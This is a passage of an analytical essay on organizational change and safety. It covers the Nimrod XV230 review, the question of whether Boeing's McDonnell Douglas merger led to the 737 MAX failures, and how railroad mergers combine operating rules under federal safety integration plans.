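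### Did the reorganizations cause the accident?

As at Texas City, the dangerous equipment was older than the reorganizations. The hazard also remained for years under the Chief Engineer's system, which Haddon-Cave considered the best the ministry had had. The reorganizations can only have affected whether someone found the hazard in time.

The order of events helps to show which changes could have mattered.

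| Change | Date | Stage of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry abolishes the post of Chief Engineer | 2000 | Not yet started |
| Ministry splits the research agency and creates QinetiQ | 2001 | BAE starts work |
| Pledger speeds up the cuts | From September 2002 | BAE at work |
| Ministry merges technical support | 2004 | BAE hands over its work |
| Ministry removes a senior officer from the chain above Baber | April 2005 | After the handover |

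The loss of the Chief Engineer's reviews and the pressure to save money better explain why Baber's team accepted BAE's work than the ministry's removal of the senior officer does, because both came before the handover. Baber told the Review that he felt "abandoned" when the officer was removed, but that happened too late to explain the team's decision. Haddon-Cave conceded that it was difficult to identify the effects of any single change to the airworthiness system, though he had no doubt about the combined effect of the changes.

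The reorganizations explain the project team's failures better than they explain BAE's. BAE, a private company that the ministry had not reorganized, made the first and most serious errors. Safety cases had also gone wrong elsewhere. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that rail companies relied too heavily on outside consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the rules. The Nimrod safety case might have been poor even if Baber had had more time, although a less distracted team would have been more likely to notice that 40% of the hazards were still open.

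An unsigned web critique, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Haddon-Cave dated the decline ten years too late. It traces the failures to an RAF supply policy of 1987, which it says the organizations under the Chief Engineers continued through the 1990s despite regular warnings from auditors. It also argues that Baber should have inherited a safety case already in progress, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one. The critique is weak evidence for such a serious charge, but the airworthiness team's warning of July 1998 shows that the Nimrod force was short of people and experience before the merger, so at least part of the decline had begun by then.

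The reorganizations probably made people less likely to find a fault that had been in the aircraft for years. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed seven factors that had combined over three decades, and he counted organizational change and funding cuts together as only one of them. The delay in replacing the aircraft was another serious problem. Without it, XV230 would probably have retired before September 2006.

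### What the people he blamed said

SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* points out that, unlike a civil air accident investigation, the Review blamed people by name. Haddon-Cave said he did so only where it was fair and in the public interest. Reason's work on just culture suggests that people who fear being named by an inquiry may be slower to report mistakes.

Cowan told the Review that the 20% figure was an "aspirational target", that he had not imposed a 20% cut on anyone's budget, and that managers would assess the risk of each change as they made it. Haddon-Cave rejected this as "somewhat naive, if not disingenuous". Assessing 900 initiatives one at a time would not show their combined effect on a team that had to carry out many of them at once. A former project leader remembered the limits as binding, saying it was "a heinous crime to go above your resource totals".

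Pledger replied that he had inherited the target and had no say in it. He admitted that he had "no idea" whether the organization could meet it, and that he did not think he was fully qualified for the job. But he said that an officer who receives a posting has to "Salute smartly and get on with it". Haddon-Cave accepted that Pledger had been handed a "poisoned chalice", but thought he should have questioned the pace of the cuts and protected safety during them.

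Baber complained of too little supervision, and Haddon-Cave agreed. At the inquest Baber blamed a "fundamental design flaw". The aircraft did have one, but his team was supposed to find such flaws when it prepared the safety case.

BAE said "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, but British and American air safety agencies both confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's board of inquiry about the fire. QinetiQ said it would learn from the report.

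### An independent authority

The ministry had twice considered giving one body responsibility for safety. After the 1998 review, a working group recommended a single authority for defence safety, but its members could not agree on how to organize it. In June 2005 the new head of logistics and the head of airworthiness policy asked the ministry to consider an authority for military aviation. In December, nine months before XV230 exploded, a study concluded that a stand-alone authority was not necessary and suggested reconsidering the question in two years.

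Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations. The most important was for a regulator independent of the people who bought and flew the aircraft. He wanted the front-line commands to have duty holders, named officers personally responsible for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. This would make it harder for responsibility to become unclear among committees, as it had before the accident. He also recommended bringing back the post of Chief Engineer.

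Safety cases would be renamed "risk cases", because the old name encouraged people to assume that an aircraft was safe. The military would write them itself, keep them short and give the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major role. Those people knew the aircraft, but the work would take up their time, and the Nimrod team had lacked time.

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, which published its rules in August 2011. The authority's safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod safety case to illustrate common mistakes.

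There is little independent evidence on whether the new system has made military flying safer. In 2016 the RAF grounded its six Sentry surveillance aircraft after a routine inspection found serious wiring problems, and press reports said their fire blankets were not fireproof. Aerossurance wrote that a discussion of the Sentry's problems at a 2017 seminar on aging aircraft raised doubts about progress since 2006, although it praised the officials dealing with the problems. The grounding can also count in the system's favor, since an inspection found the faults and the RAF stopped flying the aircraft before anyone died.

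## Whether the McDonnell Douglas merger changed Boeing's safety culture

Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, another American aircraft maker, closed in August 1997, more than 21 years before the first of the crashes that people blame on it. The gap was shorter for the Nimrod, which exploded six years after the Ministry of Defence merged its logistics commands.

According to the popular account, engineers ran Boeing until executives from McDonnell Douglas arrived and replaced an engineering culture with a financial one. The change supposedly led to two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Many people also blame the merger for the January 2024 accident in which a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of another 737 MAX in flight.

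There is good evidence that Boeing put its engineers under pressure in the years before the crashes, but much weaker evidence that the merger created this pressure.

### New leaders and a distant headquarters

Phil Condit, an engineer who was Boeing's chief executive before the merger, kept the job until 2003. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and chief operating officer, and later succeeded Condit. In 2004 Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In the same answer he said that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. His answer shows that he wanted to change the culture, but not that he succeeded or that he wanted to spend less on safety.

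The quotation appears near the beginning and at the end of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month inquiry. The committee's staff collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others. Their account of how Boeing designed the MAX rests on those records, but their short account of the merger rests mostly on press reports and employees' recollections. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan".

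In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago. Most of its engineers stayed near Seattle with the commercial airplane division, so executives in Chicago were less likely to hear about a problem without asking, as Esso's engineers were after they moved away from Longford.

Boeing also spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019 and another $17.4 billion on dividends, according to the economist William Lazonick, whom the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited. In 2011, an industry analyst had estimated that developing a completely new airplane would cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for putting new engines on the existing 737. Boeing chose the new engines two years before these buybacks began, so the buybacks cannot have left it unable to afford a new airplane, although they eventually added up to enough to develop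 four.

### The sale of the Wichita plant

In February 2005, during Stonecipher's last weeks as chief executive, Boeing agreed to sell its factory in Wichita, Kansas, to the Canadian investment firm Onex. The factory became Spirit AeroSystems, which kept building 737 fuselages and sending them to Boeing's assembly plant in Renton, near Seattle.

The sale turned colleagues into a customer and a supplier, much as privatization did on Britain's railways, and gave each company a reason to argue over who should pay for a defect. The sale is the clearest case of a McDonnell Douglas executive making a decision that later mattered to safety. It mattered to the door plug but not to the crashes, which resulted from the design of a flight control system for which Boeing was responsible.

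### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the airplane handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

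Boeing had evidence of the danger by 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing mentioned this result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never reported it to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. In December 2015 an engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on one sensor, and in 2016 others asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing kept the single sensor and removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual.

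Money influenced some of these decisions. Boeing wanted to spare its customers the expense of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if regulators required that training. Managers also rejected a backup system for measuring airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to more training.

The US Justice Department took a narrower view of the blame. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA and agreed to defer the prosecution. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Boeing negotiated that wording, and the charge concerned only what two Boeing pilots had told the FAA about MCAS. Even so, the statement is a reason not to attribute every failure on the MAX to the whole company's culture.

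### What employees reported

Current and former employees told the congressional inquiry that Boeing had once been an engineer's paradise. They said schedules and costs gradually came to matter more than engineering, and many dated the change to the merger. Their accounts are consistent, but they had chosen to contact the committee after two crashes, when the merger was already a common explanation.

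In 2000, thousands of Boeing's engineers and technical workers went on strike for 40 days. The dispute was mainly about pay and benefits, though, and engineers who are unhappy with their managers don't necessarily design worse airplanes.

Boeing's internal survey of November 2016 is better evidence of pressure, because it predates the crashes. It covered more than 520 people in the company's certification program, in which Boeing employees approve designs and inspect airplanes on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% had experienced "undue pressure", 80% of them more than once. 90% felt comfortable raising the matter with their managers, but 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

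Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, pointed out to Congress that 97% of respondents knew how to report pressure. But knowing how to report pressure does not relieve it, as the experience of BP's refinery staff showed. The survey's main weakness is that it has no earlier figure for comparison. If 39% had also felt undue pressure in 1996, the merger would not have raised that share.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton plant, gave the most detailed account of the factory. In the summer of 2018 he warned the head of the 737 program that workers were exhausted and the schedule was slipping, and he recommended pausing production, but Boeing didn't. After the first crash, Pierson, by then retired, wrote to the chief executive and then to every member of the board. The board did not reply, and the second crash came less than three weeks after that letter.

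The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. His account also fits poorly with the popular story about the merger. He wrote that employees with more than 20 years on the 737 had never seen production in such bad shape. Most of those 20 years came after the merger, so production at Renton apparently got much worse only toward the end.

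### The expert panel

After the crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of companies that certify their own large airliners. The FAA chose a panel of specialists from NASA, its own staff and elsewhere. From March 2023 to February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys by the company and its unions, and conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. It judged Boeing against Reason's five components of safety culture, which Boeing had adopted.

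The FAA published the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Senior managers described a commitment to safety, but the panel could not find evidence of it lower in the company. Many employees didn't know what the company's safety culture program was for. They doubted that its reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers about problems. Those managers might then investigate complaints about their own departments, and nobody consistently recorded the concerns employees raised in person.

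Boeing had reorganized its certification staff after the crashes to protect them from interference. The panel thought this had helped, but managers could still retaliate through pay or by choosing whom to furlough. Some engineers formally had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. Product safety made up about 4% of the executives' annual bonus for 2022, less than half the weight BP had given safety at Texas City.

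The FAA panel's finding most relevant to the merger is that Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how people use and misuse equipment, lost influence because of reorganization, decentralization, downsizing and the relocation of the headquarters. They had worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area when Boeing designed the 757 and 767, before the merger, and the panel called that work the gold standard.

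MCAS failed partly because Boeing misjudged how pilots would react, which is what human factors specialists study. This gives the headquarters move practical as well as symbolic importance. But the panel did not say when the decline happened or how much of it the move had caused, and it did not investigate whether stronger specialists would have changed MCAS.

The panel reviewed Boeing's safety policies only from 2009, when the FAA gave the company its current certification powers, so it could not compare Boeing before and after the 1997 merger. Confidentiality agreements kept the company's documents out of the report, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. If those briefings had any effect, they probably made employees more guarded, so the panel may have heard too little criticism.

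### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, the left door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet, six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

The fuselage came from Spirit with faulty rivets near the plug. Workers at Renton opened the plug so that Spirit's employees could repair the rivets, and somebody then closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025), and investigators never learned who left them out.

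The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2025 that the probable cause of the door plug blowout was Boeing's poor training, instruction and supervision of its factory workers. According to the board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, Boeing's rules allowed only certain technicians to open or close a plug, and none of them was working when somebody closed this one. Nobody recorded the job, so nobody inspected it. Only one of the roughly two dozen people on the door team had ever opened a plug, and that person was on vacation.

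A merger can cause this kind of loss of institutional knowledge, but at Boeing the pandemic is a more likely cause. The FAA panel found that manufacturing and engineering experience had declined as senior staff left or retired during the pandemic. The NTSB also blamed the FAA, whose audits had not corrected Boeing's repeated failures to record this kind of work. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the weaknesses should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News.

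The plug blew out because of what happened after workers opened it, in a plant that Boeing had owned throughout. The sale of the Wichita plant played a part, since Spirit's rivets were the reason they opened it, but a factory that Boeing owned could also have shipped a bad rivet.

### Testing the claim

The long delay doesn't rule out the merger as a cause, because Boeing rarely designs a new airliner and a change in culture might not show until it does. The more relevant gap is the 14 years between the merger and the launch of the MAX in 2011. But many other things could have changed the company in that time.

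By 2011 the people in charge were not from McDonnell Douglas. James McNerney, the chief executive who approved the MAX, had come from 3M and, before that, General Electric. Muilenburg had joined Boeing in 1985. Stonecipher had spent most of his career at General Electric and had joined McDonnell Douglas only in 1994. The merger could still have mattered if Boeing kept basing bonuses and promotions on Stonecipher's priorities after he left. Boeing may instead have adopted a management style common in large American companies, including many that had not merged.

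The 787 is another problem for the claim that the merger ruined Boeing's engineering. Boeing designed the plane entirely after the merger, so the damage should have appeared there first. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after batteries overheated, but it had been in service for seven years without a fatal accident when the first MAX crashed.

**Competition with Airbus.** In December 2010 Airbus began offering its A320 with new engines that were expected to use up to 15% less fuel. The head of Boeing's commercial airplane division told employees in January 2011 that he did not expect Boeing to do the same with the 737 and preferred a new airplane. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had launched the MAX. Competition explains why Boeing, like Airbus, updated an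 old design and why it was in a hurry, but not why it relied on a single sensor or kept the 2012 test result from the FAA.

American regulators have delegated some certification work to manufacturers since the 1920s. By the time of the expert panel's review, more than 1,000 Boeing employees did this work. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the airplane keep flying. In late 2019, 56% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Weak oversight helps explain why nobody stopped Boeing, but Boeing's engineers and managers made the original mistakes.

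Boeing had safety and production problems before its merger with McDonnell Douglas could have caused them. In 1985 a Japan Airlines 747 crashed and killed 520 people because Boeing technicians had repaired it incorrectly seven years earlier. Crashes of two 737s, in 1991 and 1994, killed 157 people. The NTSB concluded that their rudders had probably jammed and moved the wrong way, while Boeing had suggested that a pilot might have pressed the wrong pedal. In October 1997 Boeing stopped its 737 and 747 assembly lines for several weeks because it had increased production faster than its workers and suppliers could manage. The merger had taken place only two months earlier, too recently to have caused the stoppage.

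These cases show that the old Boeing was less careful than the popular account suggests, though not that it was as careless as the company that built the MAX.

| Link in the claim | What is documented | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| New leaders | Stonecipher said he meant to change the culture | Managers gave safety less weight as a result |
| Headquarters move | The FAA's panel listed it among the reasons human factors lost influence | Stronger specialists would have corrected MCAS |
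| Payments to shareholders | $43.1 billion in share buybacks, 2013–2019 | Boeing would otherwise have spent more on safety |
| Sale of the Wichita plant | Workers opened the plug to repair Spirit's rivets | A Boeing-owned factory would have avoided the defect |
| Pressure on staff | 39% of respondents reported it in 2016 | Fewer would have reported it before 1997 |
| Design of the MAX | Boeing withheld a "catastrophic" test result | The merger made such secrecy more likely |

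The merger may well have helped change Boeing's safety culture, mainly by bringing in leaders who openly wanted different priorities and by starting a period in which executives worked far from engineers. But nobody has measured that culture before and after 1997, and the decisions that led directly to the 737 MAX crashes were made more than a decade later in response to Airbus. The evidence that the merger did harm is weaker than it is for Texas City, where BP's cuts removed a control-room operator from the unit that exploded.

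### Boeing buys Spirit back

After the door plug accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and gave Boeing 90 days to propose improvements. In May 2024, Boeing delivered a safety and quality plan in which it promised more training, simpler work instructions and fewer defects from suppliers. The plan included six metrics for the FAA to track, including the hours spent redoing work. In September, the FAA announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

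Kelly Ortberg, an engineer, became chief executive in August 2024. OPB (2025) reported that Homendy credited him with many safety improvements but thought Boeing needed to do more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the NTSB also urged the FAA to assess Boeing's safety culture.

In December 2025 Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems for $4.7 billion in shares, and Airbus took over the Spirit factories that made parts for its own airplanes. Engineers in Wichita and Renton now work for the same company again, so they should find it easier to agree on who fixes a defect and where. But the purchase is also a merger, so Boeing has to combine two sets of procedures that developed separately for 20 years. Network Rail found at Grayrigg that bringing work in-house does not by itself ensure that people do it properly.

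Regulators have begun to trust Boeing more. In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each new 787. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency fully restored that authority in July 2026, after an eight-month review of Boeing's production and quality systems.

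Boeing also paid a $3.1 million fine in 2026 for a series of safety violations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The FAA had proposed the fine in September 2025, alleging that an employee had pressed one of the company's certification staff to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, before the safety plan, so they can't be used to judge whether it has worked. But they show that the pressure staff had reported in 2016 was still there seven years later, after two crashes and a reorganization meant to stop it.

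In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general began auditing how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) notes that the audit comes as the FAA returns powers to Boeing and the company tries to build the 737 MAX faster. Pierson warned about the pace of production in 2018. The FAA is again relying on Boeing's own employees to decide whether each airplane is ready to fly.

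## Combining two sets of operating rules in railroads and airlines

Mergers of railroads and airlines carry a hazard beyond cost-cutting, and it lasts for as long as people trained under one rulebook have to work under another. Two train crews who understand a rule differently can meet on the same track within hours, whereas a mistake made when Boeing combines its factory procedures with those of Spirit AeroSystems may stay hidden in an airplane for months.

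### Why the changeover is dangerous

A railroad's operating rules specify what each signal means, how fast a train may pass it, who can give a crew permission to enter a stretch of track, and how to repeat that permission over the radio. Two railroads' rules can differ on all of these points even if each set is safe on its own. Combining them is dangerous when a crew follows one set while the dispatcher, who controls train movements from an office, follows the other.

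Crews and dispatchers also have to know the territory. A crew needs to remember where a line starts downhill and how early to brake. Norfolk Southern, which runs freight trains in the eastern United States, gives a new dispatcher at least 12 weeks of supervised work at one desk and another four weeks to learn a second, according to Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's *Safety Integration Plan* (2026). A merger that moves dispatchers to unfamiliar lines makes them learn much of this again, even if the rules stay the same.

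Combining computer systems is a third difficulty. A railroad's systems record which cars are in each train and which carry dangerous chemicals. If the two companies' databases don't match, a crew can set off with the wrong list.

Burlington Northern and Santa Fe merged in 1995 to form BNSF. The Federal Railroad Administration and Surface Transportation Board's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998), a proposal for new safety rules, describes offices that then printed inaccurate train lists because the two railroads' databases were incompatible. BNSF also told its staff to identify each train by the letters "BNSF" and the locomotive's number, but some Burlington Northern and Santa Fe locomotives had the same number, so two trains could have the same name.

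BNSF at first kept both companies' safety procedures in force, and people who worked in unfamiliar territory did not know which standard applied. Keeping both sets would have been reasonable only if everyone had stayed on their old lines.

In February 1996 a BNSF freight train derailed while descending Cajon Pass in California, killing the conductor and the brakeman. A two-way device at the rear of a train lets the engineer apply the brakes from the back, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) thought a working one might have prevented the accident. Field staff knew that many of these devices could not communicate with the locomotive, but nobody had told senior managers. The FRA counted this as a failure of the merger. But it also traced the problem to Burlington Northern's practices before the merger, so BNSF may only have failed to correct a weakness it inherited.

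### Union Pacific and Southern Pacific

The Surface Transportation Board (STB), the federal agency that decides whether railroads may merge, approved Union Pacific's purchase of Southern Pacific on August 6, 1996. The following summer, three collisions on the combined railroad killed seven people in about two months.

The first happened on June 22, 1997, when two freight trains collided head-on at Devine, Texas, killing four people. The line had no signals, so trains were kept apart only by the permissions a dispatcher read to each crew over the radio. The NTSB found that the dispatcher had given a crew the wrong information and had not caught the error when the crew read it back. It blamed Union Pacific's managers for lacking an adequate policy on dispatchers' workload, and the FRA for setting no standards for dispatching.

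On July 2 a train at Delia, Kansas, failed to stop in a siding and hit a train passing on the main line, killing an engineer. In August, runaway locomotives struck a train near Fort Worth and killed two more employees.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sent dozens of inspectors to Union Pacific. According to the FRA and the Surface Transportation Board, the railroad had cut at least 1,500 jobs after the merger while traffic was increasing, and lines in Texas became congested. Stalled trains kept their crews out longer, and overworked crews and supervisors had more chances to make mistakes. The inspectors also found poorly trained dispatchers, incompatible databases, and drug and alcohol testing that did not follow Union Pacific's own program.

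The clearest case of conflict between two sets of operating rules was on the old Southern Pacific lines. Union Pacific paid experienced Southern Pacific employees to leave, then authorized its own employees to work that territory without training them in the territory's rules. The people who knew the lines left just as newcomers needed to ask about them. The Federal Railroad Administration called the result a "fundamental breakdown in sound railroad safety practices".

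This account comes from a regulator that was arguing for a new rule and had itself been blamed for the Devine collision. The fatal collisions also support the account less well than the inspections do. The lines at Devine and Delia had belonged to Union Pacific before the merger, so unfamiliar Southern Pacific rules are not the obvious explanation there. If the merger contributed, it more likely did so by overloading the dispatchers and supervisors who ran the whole network, because they had to absorb another railroad while keeping their own running.

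Customers suffered for longer, because freight backed up around Houston in 1997 and the congestion lasted well into 1998. The Surface Transportation Board (STB) issued emergency orders that let other railroads carry some of the traffic.

### The safety integration plan

While Union Pacific was still in trouble, two other railroads, CSX and Norfolk Southern, asked to buy Conrail and divide it between them. The FRA read their proposals and found that neither railroad had a systematic plan for combining operations or a full assessment of how the deal would affect safety. At the FRA's request, the STB ordered both companies in November 1997 to write detailed plans.

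In 1998, the two agencies proposed making such plans a general requirement, and the final rule took effect as Part 244 of the federal transportation regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002) requires the largest freight railroads, known as Class I, to file a safety integration plan when they want to merge with one another, or with a medium-sized railroad if the two will combine operations.

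For each subject, the railroad must describe how the companies differ, how the combined railroad will operate, what steps will get it there and when each will start and finish, and how many people and how much money it will assign to the work. Most of the subjects cover things that had recently gone wrong.

| Subject | What the plan must set out | What had gone wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Courses for employees who get a new territory or new rules | Union Pacific crews worked Southern Pacific lines untrained |
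| Dispatching | Which system will survive, how to switch to it and how to set workloads | BNSF did not coordinate its two dispatching systems |
| Staffing | Numbers in each affected job, now and later, including safety managers | Union Pacific cut 1,500 or more jobs as traffic grew |
| Information systems | How to exchange train lists and hazardous materials records | BNSF offices printed inaccurate train lists |
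| Corporate culture | How the cultures differ, how this affects practice and how to combine them | Union Pacific and Southern Pacific had different histories and habits |

Regulations rarely make a company describe its culture. The 1998 proposal defined corporate culture partly by management's attitudes to safety. The final rule dropped attitudes and defined culture as the commitments, directives and practices by which managers and employees run the railroad. Inspectors can check these more easily than attitudes, but a company can also more easily describe its programs without saying whether people trust them.

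The FRA decides whether the merger's safety plan gives "a reasonable assurance of safety at every step of the transaction". It looks for a complete and clear document that describes a workable way to combine the two railroads. The STB then decides whether to approve the merger, considering competition and service as well as safety, and can make compliance with the plan a condition of approval.

After approval, the railroad must follow the plan until it has fully combined the properties. It can propose changes, which take effect after 30 days unless the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) acts sooner. The FRA reports on progress to the Surface Transportation Board (STB) for up to five years, but stops earlier if the STB has set a shorter oversight period or the FRA declares the integration complete.

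The FRA can fine a railroad that departs from its plan. Its 1998 proposal limited most fines to $11,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, which is a small amount for a company that earns billions. The FRA's power to issue orders matters more. For example, the proposal said the agency could order a railroad to stop combined operations that it started after the FRA had rejected its plan.

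Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a railroad can file its safety integration plan up to 60 days after it applies to merge. By then the railroad has normally signed the deal and promised investors savings. The plan can still change how the companies combine, but it comes too late to have much effect on the savings they expect.

To support its 1998 proposal, the FRA cited the case of Wisconsin Central, a regional railroad that sent managers to repair track and run trains after it bought a smaller neighbor that was short of workers. The agency said that this left too little supervision. It also called the accident rate "static", although the rate fell about 24%, from 13.79 to 10.54 accidents per million train miles. The agency may have been right about supervision, but its figures do not show that safety suffered.

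### Conrail and Canadian Pacific–Kansas City Southern

Only a few mergers have been large enough to test the plans. Conrail and the most recent merger both had serious service problems, but no series of fatal collisions like the one in 1997.

The plans for Conrail clearly changed how CSX and Norfolk Southern prepared. The buyers had no systematic plan at first, but later had one that the FRA and the STB's environmental staff found satisfactory. The STB published the plans for public comment and made compliance a condition of its approval in 1998. The two agencies signed an agreement under which the FRA would report on the integration at least every two years and could ask the STB to order corrections. The railroads had almost a year to prepare between the approval and June 1, 1999, when they divided Conrail's operations.

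Service still deteriorated. Trains backed up, computer systems lost track of cars, and some customers moved their freight to trucks for months. Crews and dispatchers faced some of the same pressures as Union Pacific's, but the congestion did not lead to a comparable run of deadly accidents.

The plans probably do not account for all of that difference. Three fatal collisions in one summer is a small number, and chance may have played a large part in both cases. The plans also did not ensure that the buyers maintained their tracks. In 2000, CSX signed a safety agreement with the FRA after inspectors found widespread track defects. Those defects may have resulted more from CSX's own maintenance than from the purchase, but a safety integration plan has to cover track maintenance.

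Canadian Pacific bought Kansas City Southern in 2023 and became CPKC, the first railroad to link Canada, the United States and Mexico. The two networks met end to end at Kansas City, so most crews could keep working on the lines they knew. CPKC reported the lowest train accident rate of any Class I railroad in both 2023 and 2024. But Canadian Pacific had already led the industry for many years before the merger, so the result suggests only that the merger did not worsen a good safety record. It is not evidence that the merger plan improved safety.

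In May 2025, two years after the purchase, CPKC moved the former Kansas City Southern lines in the United States to Canadian Pacific's computer systems. Shipments stalled for weeks in Louisiana, Mississippi and eastern Texas, and the STB demanded regular reports on the recovery. Nobody reported a serious accident caused by the changeover. But a system that loses track of freight cars can lose track of one carrying chlorine, so service failures of this kind deserve attention from safety regulators too.

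Congestion is also a warning sign because at Union Pacific it meant longer hours, tired crews and supervisors with no time to supervise. CPKC may have avoided accidents because it changed its systems late and in one region, when the rest of the railroad could still help. Accident rates across many mergers would be a better test than these few cases.

### Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

The next attempt to combine two railroads' operating rules may be much larger. Union Pacific, which runs about 32,880 miles of railroad in the western United States, wants to buy Norfolk Southern, which has about 19,200 miles in the East. The combined railroad would be the first to cover the country from coast to coast.

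The Surface Transportation Board (STB) rejected Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's first merger application in January 2026. Its *Union Pacific Corporation and Union Pacific Railroad Company—Control—Norfolk Southern Corporation* (2026) explains that parts of the merger agreement were missing and that the market share projections did not match the companies' claims about growth. The companies filed a revised application on April 30. The STB accepted it in May but paused the case until they supplied more information, then resumed it on August 18. In September, the board unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss the application.

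The Surface Transportation Board (STB) set deadlines of November 18, 2026, for comments and objections and February 16, 2027, for responses (*STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger*, 2026). Union Pacific's Kenny Rocker told customers that a public hearing would follow after March 29, that final briefs were due on May 28, and that the decision would come within 90 days of the STB closing the record. Union Pacific (2026) expects to complete the purchase in the second half of 2027. If the STB approves it, most crews are unlikely to change rulebooks before 2028.

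#### What the safety plan proposes

The companies filed a safety plan with their revised application instead of waiting the 60 days the rule allows. The plan is about 170 pages long, excluding appendices, and remains a proposal until the FRA approves it.

The companies' main argument is that the merger joins two networks end to end. The lines meet at cities such as Chicago, St. Louis, Memphis and New Orleans and hardly overlap elsewhere, so the companies expect fewer problems than in a merger meant to eliminate duplicate routes. This is a good argument about territory. A Norfolk Southern engineer in Virginia should keep working on familiar track, whereas Union Pacific and Southern Pacific had overlapping routes across much of the West.

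Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern plan to make the General Code of Operating Rules, which Union Pacific and most other American railroads use, the core of their combined rulebook. Norfolk Southern's engineers will therefore have to learn new rules, although the railroad's own rules resemble the General Code in organization and content. Some of its crews will also continue to use a third set, the northeastern rules, on certain lines that belong to other railroads. Norfolk Southern's employees are to follow their old rules until they have been trained in the new ones, and to take refresher training every year instead of every three years.

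The timetable in Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's plan counts from the day Union Pacific takes control.

| Step | Planned timing |
|---|---|
| Train Norfolk Southern staff in Union Pacific's rules | Year 1 |
| Adopt one set of operating rules | Year 1 |
| Analyze the hazards facing the combined railroad | Years 1 to 3 |
| Move Norfolk Southern to Union Pacific's training platforms | Years 2 to 3 |
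| Combine computer systems | Within about three years |
| Set up confidential reporting of close calls | Not yet decided |

The hazard analysis starts when the rulebook changes and finishes about two years later. Early results could still help, but a railroad would learn more by analyzing the hazards of a new rulebook before adopting it. The companies do intend to compare their critical rules side by side, and they start reviewing their operating rules before the purchase closes.

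The plan is also vague about resources. The rule calls for people and money within named budgets, but the companies' timetable for culture and training lists only departments, such as "Safety" or "Training". Union Pacific's rules team, which will help match the new rules to the training programs, has a director and two other people. They can call on a large training department, but tens of thousands of employees will depend on their work.

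#### Whose safety culture survives?

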